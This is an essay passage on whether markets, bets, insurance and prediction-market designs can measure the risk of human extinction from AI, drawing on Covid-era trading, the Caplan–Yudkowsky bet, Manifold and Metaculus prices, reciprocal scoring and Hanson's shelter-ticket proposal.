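The S&P 500 fell by 34% in less than five weeks from its February 2020 record, and had recovered the entire loss by August. Few people predicted both movements. A trader who sold the index short on the day China sealed off Wuhan would have gained about 33% if she had closed the position two months later. If she had held it until the end of the year, she would have lost about 13%, even though the pandemic had turned out as badly as she feared.

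The best-known winner was Pershing Square, Bill Ackman's hedge fund firm. In late February it bought insurance against companies defaulting on their bonds, which was still cheap because few investors expected many defaults. It paid $27 million in premiums and commissions. By 23 March it had sold the insurance for $2.6 billion, and it put much of the money into shares near their lowest prices. Pershing Square could profit without waiting for companies to default because the insurance rose in value as soon as other investors became frightened, while banks were still open and able to pay.

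Bonds were harder to bet on, as Yudkowsky noted when he used Covid as his example of a foreseeable disaster. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 1.9% at the start of 2020 to about 0.5% on 9 March because investors wanted safe assets. It then more than doubled over the next nine days as many investors sold bonds to raise cash. Someone who had foreseen the pandemic in January could easily have lost money betting on interest rates in March.

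The record share prices of February 2020 were not obviously a mistake, because China might have contained the virus, as governments had contained SARS in 2003. If a pandemic would cut share prices by a third, a 10% chance of one justified a fall of only about 3%. Prices had also recovered by August. If the August prices were right, shares were more badly mispriced in the March panic than at the February record.

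Covid is a good model for an AI crisis that builds in public over several weeks, frightens investors and leaves the financial system working. People who took the early evidence seriously had about seven weeks, from the first report of the outbreak to the stock market's record high, to trade while markets were still calm. Covid is no guide to a disaster that leaves no such time to trade, or to one that nobody survives.

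### Bets against American mortgages

A few traders saw years before the 2008 financial crisis that many Americans would not repay their mortgages. Michael Burry began betting against mortgage bonds in 2005, but his investors nearly made him give up the trade. His fund managed several hundred million dollars, while Americans with poor credit owed about $1.3 trillion on mortgages by 2007.

His bets were also unlikely to correct the price. He couldn't sell borrowed houses, so he bought insurance on mortgage bonds from banks. The banks could package the risk as new securities and sell them to investors who wanted higher yields. Pessimists were thus supplying optimists with more of the securities they wanted to own, and prices stayed high until homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. John Paulson's hedge funds made the same kind of bet with much more money and better timing, and earned about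 $15 billion in 2007.

People survived the crisis and most of these bets paid off, though partly because governments rescued firms that had sold such insurance. The comparison with AI is close for a boom or a crash, where the limits of arbitrage again mean that a small group can be right for years without moving the price, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to pay.

### Histories written in markets that survived

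In June 2025, American shares dipped during missile strikes in the Middle East and quickly recovered. The Economist reported that young investors had a phrase for this, "Nothing ever happens", and bought shares whenever a crisis made them cheaper. Their strategy had worked well, but its record comes only from markets that stayed open.

In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) examined what happens when researchers study only investments that lasted. They treated a market as a price that moves at random and disappears if it falls below some floor. Of the markets that come close to the floor, only those that recover stay in the sample. Past returns therefore look better than investors could have expected at the time, and falling prices seem to bounce back more reliably than they do, which encourages people to buy in a crisis.

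Suppose every market returns 5% in a normal year but has a 2% chance each year of closing for good and wiping out its investors. The expected return is 2.9% a year. After 50 years about 36% of the markets remain, and a researcher who studied only those would see a 5% return every year and no sign that a market could close.

Goetzmann (2000), in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, describes how he and Philippe Jorion checked for survivorship bias using data from 39 markets. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. War or revolution had closed many of those markets for a time. But when Goetzmann and Jorion weighted the other countries by the size of their economies, the gap with the United States was less than one percentage point a year, too little to explain why American shares had done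 so much better than bonds.

Researchers can partly correct for lost markets by collecting their old prices, as Goetzmann and Jorion did. Russian investors lost everything after 1917, but historians in other countries could still record it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to record the loss. If twenty past crises had each carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 36% chance of surviving them all, and the survivors would have a record of twenty false alarms. Even if they counted their own survival as ordinary evidence, it would favour no risk over a 5% risk per crisis by only 2.8 to one.

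## Bets and prediction markets on human extinction

History is a poor guide to the risk of extinction because only survivors can write it, so a few people have tried betting on extinction directly. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation.

Under these terms, Caplan pays Yudkowsky up front, so that Yudkowsky can use the money before the world ends. Yudkowsky pays back twice that amount only if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. Caplan wrote that he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases.

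The economist Scott Sumner commented under Caplan's announcement that, apart from the publicity, this was simply a loan. A mortgage would also go unpaid after the end of the world. He was right about the payments. Money that doubles in 13 years grows by 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that a ten-year version is equivalent to a loan at 7.18% with nothing to repay until the end. It suggests that landowners who expect doom look for a mortgage with a similar repayment schedule.

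### What the terms reveal about belief

Suppose a safe investment returns 2% a year after inflation. Over 13 years, $100 would grow to $129. If p is the chance that AI ends the world by 2030, the bet is fair when the expected repayment equals that sum:

(1 − p) × $200 = $129, so p = 35%.

The 35% threshold applies only to people choosing between spending money now and spending it in 2030. They should take the $100 if they think doom is likelier than that, and hand it over if they think it less likely. If Caplan would otherwise have kept his $100 in inflation-protected bonds, he should prefer the bet whatever he thinks of AI, provided he trusts Yudkowsky to pay. The bonds and Yudkowsky's debt would both be useless after the end of the world, but if the world carried on, the bonds would give him $129 and Yudkowsky would give him $200.

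The borrower's decision can likewise be independent of his beliefs about AI. A bank that charged 7% after inflation would want $241 in 2030, and it couldn't collect after an apocalypse either. Anyone who needs a loan and can't get a better rate should take Caplan's terms, even if he thinks AI is harmless.

The risk of default matters as much as the risk of extinction, because Caplan gets nothing in either case. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky won't pay in a world that survives, the bet is fair for him at a 28% chance of extinction instead of 35%. If he thinks the chance of default is 35%, he breaks even only if he is certain the world will survive. One reader of his post thought the most likely problem was that one side would forget to settle. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on his beliefs about AI, since someone who expects the world to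 end has little reason to set money aside.

Yudkowsky's motive makes the bet still harder to interpret. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He said he therefore wanted Caplan's remarkable luck to favor the world's survival, and that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

A reader called "entirelyuseless" reported an older bet that is closer to the point in dispute. In 2008 he paid Yudkowsky $10, and he will get $1,000 plus inflation if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, the bet is fair if there is a 1% chance of both happening. The payment would come due after the event they disagree about, in a world where money still has value. But Yudkowsky also keeps the $10 if nobody builds such an AI, so the odds reflect both his confidence that it would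 be fatal and his doubts about whether it will exist.

### Larger stakes and the problem of security

Nobody else took Caplan's terms for nine years. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, then accepted $250 and promised to repay $500 plus inflation by the same date. Because the bet had less than four years to run, the implied interest is at least 19% a year, and the break-even chance of doom rises to about 46%.

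Colbourn had already made a much bigger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who described it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, so the only risk that mattered to him was default. His alternative was to invest in global shares, which he expected to turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the period. To match that, he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum on average, and he expected to receive 90%. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that nobody would be around to repay, so his expected repayment, before inflation, equalled the €10,000.

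Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum told Colbourn he had made a bad deal. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn should have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. He answered that banks had refused him because his income was irregular, and that loans secured on cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and carried their own risks. Colbourn bet mainly to show that he meant what he said. He thought a small sum would attract no attention, because Yudkowsky's bet already existed, and he offered to bet up to $250,000.

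Lenders want security for a bet of that size. To guarantee a payment of €20,000, Colbourn would have to lock up €20,000 now and would get only €10,000 to spend. If he is right about the end of the world, he would be better off spending his own money. He could instead pledge a house and keep using it, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. The bets therefore stay small or depend on the borrower's reputation, and neither kind can support a market between strangers.

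### Prices that nobody can correct

Prediction markets normally solve the trust problem by taking everyone's stake in advance. For extinction contracts, this brings back the problem that paying the "yes" side upfront removed. A contract might pay $1 if humanity is extinct by the end of 2050, about 24 years from now. The buyer of a "yes" pays today and can never collect the $1, so she can profit only by reselling the contract.

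Selling a "yes", which is the same as buying a "no", can be profitable, but as with any contract that takes a long time to settle, the stake could be earning interest elsewhere. If savings earn 4% and the exchange pays no interest on stakes, even a seller certain that humanity will survive does better with a savings account unless the "yes" sells for more than 61 cents.

If r is the interest rate elsewhere and T the number of years to wait, selling becomes worthwhile above

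1 − (1 + r)^(−T).

Below that level, nobody has a reason to push the price down by selling and holding to the end, so the price can stay wherever the last buyer left it, whether at 5 cents or 55. The threshold is the same for a trader who believes extinction is likely and one who believes it is impossible, because the savings account would also be worthless after extinction.

An exchange can lower the threshold by paying interest on stakes. The table assumes that savings earn 4% elsewhere and that traders reinvest any yearly interest from the exchange at the same rate.

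| Years until the contract resolves | Selling a "yes" pays above this price: no interest on stakes | 3% interest on stakes | 4% interest on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 cents | 3 cents | 0 |
| 10 | 32 cents | 11 cents | 0 |
| 24 | 61 cents | 28 cents | 0 |
| 73 | 94 cents | 81 cents | 0 |

If an exchange pays interest, the range of prices that can persist narrows, but the price doesn't move towards the probability of extinction. With full interest, selling "yes" is profitable at any price above zero, and holding "yes" to the end never is. The price should then fall to zero whatever traders believe, which makes it even less informative than it would be without interest. This matches the earlier result that a contract on survival is worth exactly as much as a safe bond.

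### Current prices and the law

The best-known prices for human extinction from AI come from sites where nobody risks money. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, which the company says traders can't cash out. Metaculus gives its forecasters points.

| Question | Site | Probability | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030? | Manifold | 5% | 1,105 | June 2026 |
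| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2100? | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| Will humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause? | Metaculus | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | Metaculus | 35% | 413 | November 2025 |

Traders had exchanged 7.3 million mana on the 2030 question and 4.2 million on the 2100 question, which is a lot by Manifold's standards. Yet Manifold's probability of extinction by AI for 2100 is 14 times the probability of extinction from any cause on Metaculus, in jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). Both can't be right, since extinction by AI can't be likelier than extinction from all causes. If two exchanges priced an election so differently, traders would buy on one and sell on the other. Here they can't move mana to Metaculus, and a "yes" would pay them nothing because they would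 be dead.

Both sites also give people reasons to forecast a low probability or not take part. A Manifold trader who bought "no" on the 2030 question at 95% would earn about 1.5% a year, and on the 2100 question about 0.2%. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, on LessWrong, notes that she can earn more on other questions. On Metaculus, jzima's question is due to resolve on 2 January 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead even if AI does no harm. Scores can be calculated only if someone survives, and in that case a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% gets a better score for saying 0.1%.

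A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, called the prices "mana-weighted polls", which seems right. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but it can measure this only on questions that have resolved, and a four-point error would equal most of a 5% price.

Kalshi, an American exchange that uses dollars, and Polymarket, which uses a digital currency pegged to the dollar, have both offered contracts on AI that settle within months or a few years. Examples include which company will have the top-ranked model and whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. Traders stake real money on these contracts, but a contract on an announcement pays out if the company makes the claim, whether or not it is true. The company may have commercial reasons to make the claim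 early or to avoid making it. Kalshi started paying interest on open positions in 2024, which helps with the slower of these contracts but not with bets on extinction.

American law also restricts what such exchanges can list. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of derivatives, block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gambling or crime if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Extinction isn't on that list, but a contract on terrorists using AI to make a pathogen is plainly covered. A contract on a faulty AI system shutting down a power grid probably isn't. The law therefore most restricts contracts on some of the smaller disasters that would make the best warning signs.

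### Contracts on smaller disasters

A contract that pays out if an AI disaster kills a million people would leave plenty of survivors to collect. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could buy it, and its price might be evidence about the risk of extinction. Scrooge McDuck suggests using the power-law pattern found in plagues, wars and financial crashes, where the largest events are rare but far larger than the mid-sized ones. In a power law, the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−a), so a larger a means that big disasters are rarer relative to small ones.

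Suppose traders see a 10% chance that AI kills more than a million people by 2050. Extinction would kill about eight billion, 8,000 times as many. If death tolls follow a power law with tail exponent a, the implied chance of extinction is about 0.1% when a is 0.5 and about 1% when a is 0.25. Researchers can estimate a for earthquakes or wars from hundreds of cases, but there have been no AI disasters on that scale, so the extinction estimate depends on an unknown value of a.

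AI may not follow such a curve. The Manifold question *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* covers deaths within a period of less than three months. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where this happened, AI would kill everyone, and that it was much less likely to kill that many and stop, with Manifold still able to settle the bet. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a similar Metaculus forecast, which gives an extreme AI disaster a 50% chance of wiping out most of humanity. If an AI capable of killing millions would usually go on to kill everyone, a low price for the smaller disaster doesn't show that the risk of extinction is low.

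Insurance and catastrophe bonds would stake much larger sums on the same kind of question. An investor in a catastrophe bond lends money and earns extra interest, but loses some or all of the principal to the insurer if a specified disaster happens. The money is held in a trust account, so the insurer need not worry that the investor will default.

A bond might pay six percentage points more than a Treasury bill, but leave its investors with nothing if an AI-driven cyberattack causes more than $50 billion of damage within a year. If investors demand extra interest equal to three times their expected loss, they see a 2% chance of such an attack, or 4% if they demand only one and a half times. The risk of extinction hardly affects the extra interest, because extinction would make the Treasury bill worthless too. Insurance premiums also leave out the most extreme losses, since a company that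 caps its payout at $1 billion charges nothing for damage beyond that.

Such a bond also needs a precise definition of the disaster. The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017, but their payout conditions were so strict that poor countries got no money until Covid had spread around the world. Attributing damage to AI would be harder than counting infections, since after a large cyberattack nobody may be able to prove how much a model contributed. Still, insurers pay people to study such risks and can check their estimates every year, so for disasters that people survive, their prices are better evidence than prices in mana.

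### Conditional contracts

Governments would like to know how large the risk is and which policies reduce it. A conditional contract pays according to the outcome if a condition is met, and otherwise returns everyone's stake. Traders could use such contracts to price the chance of a major AI disaster if countries sign a treaty limiting AI, and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two prices is not necessarily the effect of the treaty.

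The difference between market prices conditional on a treaty and on no treaty could easily have the wrong sign as an estimate of the treaty's effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that a treaty would halve the chance of disaster, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it is safe. Suppose also that governments have a 60% chance of signing if AI is dangerous, because they are frightened, and a 10% chance if it is safe. Prices in a well-informed market would then imply an 8.6% chance of disaster with a treaty and a 6.8% chance without one. Someone who took these prices at face value would oppose the treaty, even though it would halve the risk.

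Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the example of mask mandates during the Covid pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government requires them, because governments do so when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. A minister needs to know this, but nobody can ever observe the answer, so forecasters must be paid by some other standard.

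### Paying forecasters for agreement

One possible standard for settling these bets is a later forecast. *Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A trader who thinks experts will raise their estimate of extinction from 5% to 20% by 2029 could buy at 5 cents and collect 20 cents while there is still time to spend it. The contract pays her for foreseeing a change of opinion, so Yudkowsky's objection about the need for a later public observation applies. If opinion doesn't move before a sudden takeover, the contract pays 5 cents and she makes no profit, despite being right about the risk.

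Waiting longer to settle a market on extinction risk doesn't remove survivorship bias. One Manifold contract, *If humanity survives to 2100*, is about what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. A poll of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences that count as experts will settle it. In September 2025, its 17 traders expected the answer to be 38%. The experts of 2100 may understand AI far better than anyone does now, but only those in surviving worlds will answer the poll, and a dangerous technology tends to look safer in hindsight if it killed nobody.

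Karger and colleagues instead pay forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity sometimes did. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

The danger is that people agree on an answer that takes little work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. Each answer is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does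 the careful modelling, and expect careful modelling to lead to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten checkable questions about what the weather, oil prices, Covid cases and other matters would be on 30 June. They promised $100 each to the five people in one group whose forecasts were most accurate, and to the five in another whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. People in a control group could win $100 only by lottery.

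| Group | People | Median error relative to the control group's average (lower is better) | Same, counting the whole range of each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Judged by closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control group | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are in standard deviations. On the main measure, the two incentives worked equally well, and both beat the lottery. On the wider measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03). The result is encouraging for questions that people could in principle check. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, so the group that had to match them was predicting the forecasts of people who had a reason to be accurate. On extinction, the panel's forecasts couldn't be scored against an outcome either.

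A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from Covid, with bonuses for matching the other team's median. The two teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Their forecasts matched each other far better than they matched the outcome. Their median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September.

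Most of the forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Honest reporting is harder for a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This reasoning works for articles, but less well for an unusual argument about AI that all 50 have read and rejected.

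Even so, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for this subject in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), as a supplement to scoring by outcomes. The method gives people a reason to work on a question that would otherwise reward no effort, and it can show whether careful people reach similar answers.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a version closer to a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market may end at random. The last forecast is then used in place of the actual outcome to set everyone's pay, except for the last few forecasters, who get a flat fee.

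If the previous forecast was q₀, a forecaster says q and the final forecast is f, she earns

f × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)),

multiplied by whatever stake the organiser chooses. Suppose she raises the forecast from 20% to 40%. If the last person says 50%, she earns 0.20. If the last person says 10%, she loses 0.19. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd that lazily agrees on one number makes no money.

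A forecaster might lie, since the last person will see her forecast and may believe it. To prevent this, the design requires enough people between her and the end, each with fresh information, that her forecast has little influence on the last one. An organiser who wants about 40 scored forecasters, with at least ten people between each of them and the end, would give the market a 2% chance of stopping after every forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty is then each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

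Two of those assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that all forecasters start from the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. People who argue about AI extinction have been reading one another for years and still disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. The second is that each newcomer brings information that is independent of what the others know, given the truth, but the hundredth person to read the same essays adds very little. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step.

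Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* describes experimental work on simpler versions, in which people traded in pairs of otherwise identical markets, one settled by events and the other by the market itself. Prices in each pair moved together more than in randomly matched markets, and average accuracy was practically the same. An earlier laboratory study by Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, *Self-resolving information markets* (2018), also found very similar trading. The proposed explanation is that traders need something to agree on, and the obvious choice is to take the question at face value.

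The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market settled by its own price as a bubble with no fundamental value. One market settled this way correctly predicted the outcomes of 75% of attempts to replicate scientific studies, but the survey dismisses it as evidence for the method. The organisers used the final prices because the replications took too long, and the traders had expected real results when they placed their bets.

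Peter McCluskey, an investor, also points out in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) that when the closing price settles the market, a rich trader can push that price wherever she likes without losing money on any later event. Stopping the market at random helps, because if ten traders in a hundred are manipulators, they have about a 10% chance of setting the final forecast. An AI company with billions at stake might still pay for that chance. McCluskey thinks the method could be useful if evidence about AI builds up gradually, since later forecasters would then know more than earlier ones. If life goes on normally until a sudden takeover, the last forecaster would know no more than the first, and the market would reward earlier forecasters for predicting a forecast no better informed than their own.

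### Tickets to a shelter

In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson, a colleague of Caplan's at George Mason University, proposed selling places in a disaster shelter rather than promises of money after a disaster. He imagined a stocked shelter, perhaps in a mine, with room for forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and thirty members of the public. People would trade tickets for the public places years in advance, with each ticket valid for particular dates. If disaster struck on those dates, the experts would seal the doors with the ticket holders inside.

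A ticket's price would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson proposed to correct for this by building an equally plain hotel next to each shelter. The number of hotel tickets people would trade for one shelter ticket would measure the danger. He calculated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

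Suppose a week at the hotel costs $100, and a ticket holder would pay $1 million for a place in the shelter if disaster struck that week. If she thinks there is a 0.01% chance of a disaster and a 50% chance that she would reach the shelter in time, the protection is worth $50 to her, so one shelter ticket should trade for 1.5 hotel tickets. If the chance of disaster doubles, it should trade for two. Tickets valid only if a government adopts a certain policy could show whether people expect the policy to make them safer, although frightened governments would distort those prices, as they would with a treaty on AI.

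Hanson thought such tickets might escape laws against gambling, since they are contracts for a real service. He accepted that ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost of the shelters and that someone would have to subsidise them for the information and the extra chance of survival. A reader objected that people in power would seize the tickets when they were needed. Hanson's answer to such worries was that the prices would still work if there was a substantial chance that the shelter would honour its tickets. The risk of a broken promise would distort a comparison between policies only if it were much higher under one policy than under the other.

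*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* accepts that shelter tickets might get around the problem that nobody would be left to collect on an extinction bet. But it doubts that markets can correct people who are irrational about such risks, because the disasters that would test their judgement almost never happen. Until one does, ticket prices would depend on how people feel about spending four years underground.

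A more basic difficulty for AI is that the shelter has to work. A mine full of food protects people from a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but a hostile AI could search for them. If ticket holders thought it would break in 98 times out of a hundred, the protection in the example would be worth $1 instead of $50, and a shelter ticket would trade for 1.01 hotel tickets, about the same as if everyone thought AI was harmless.
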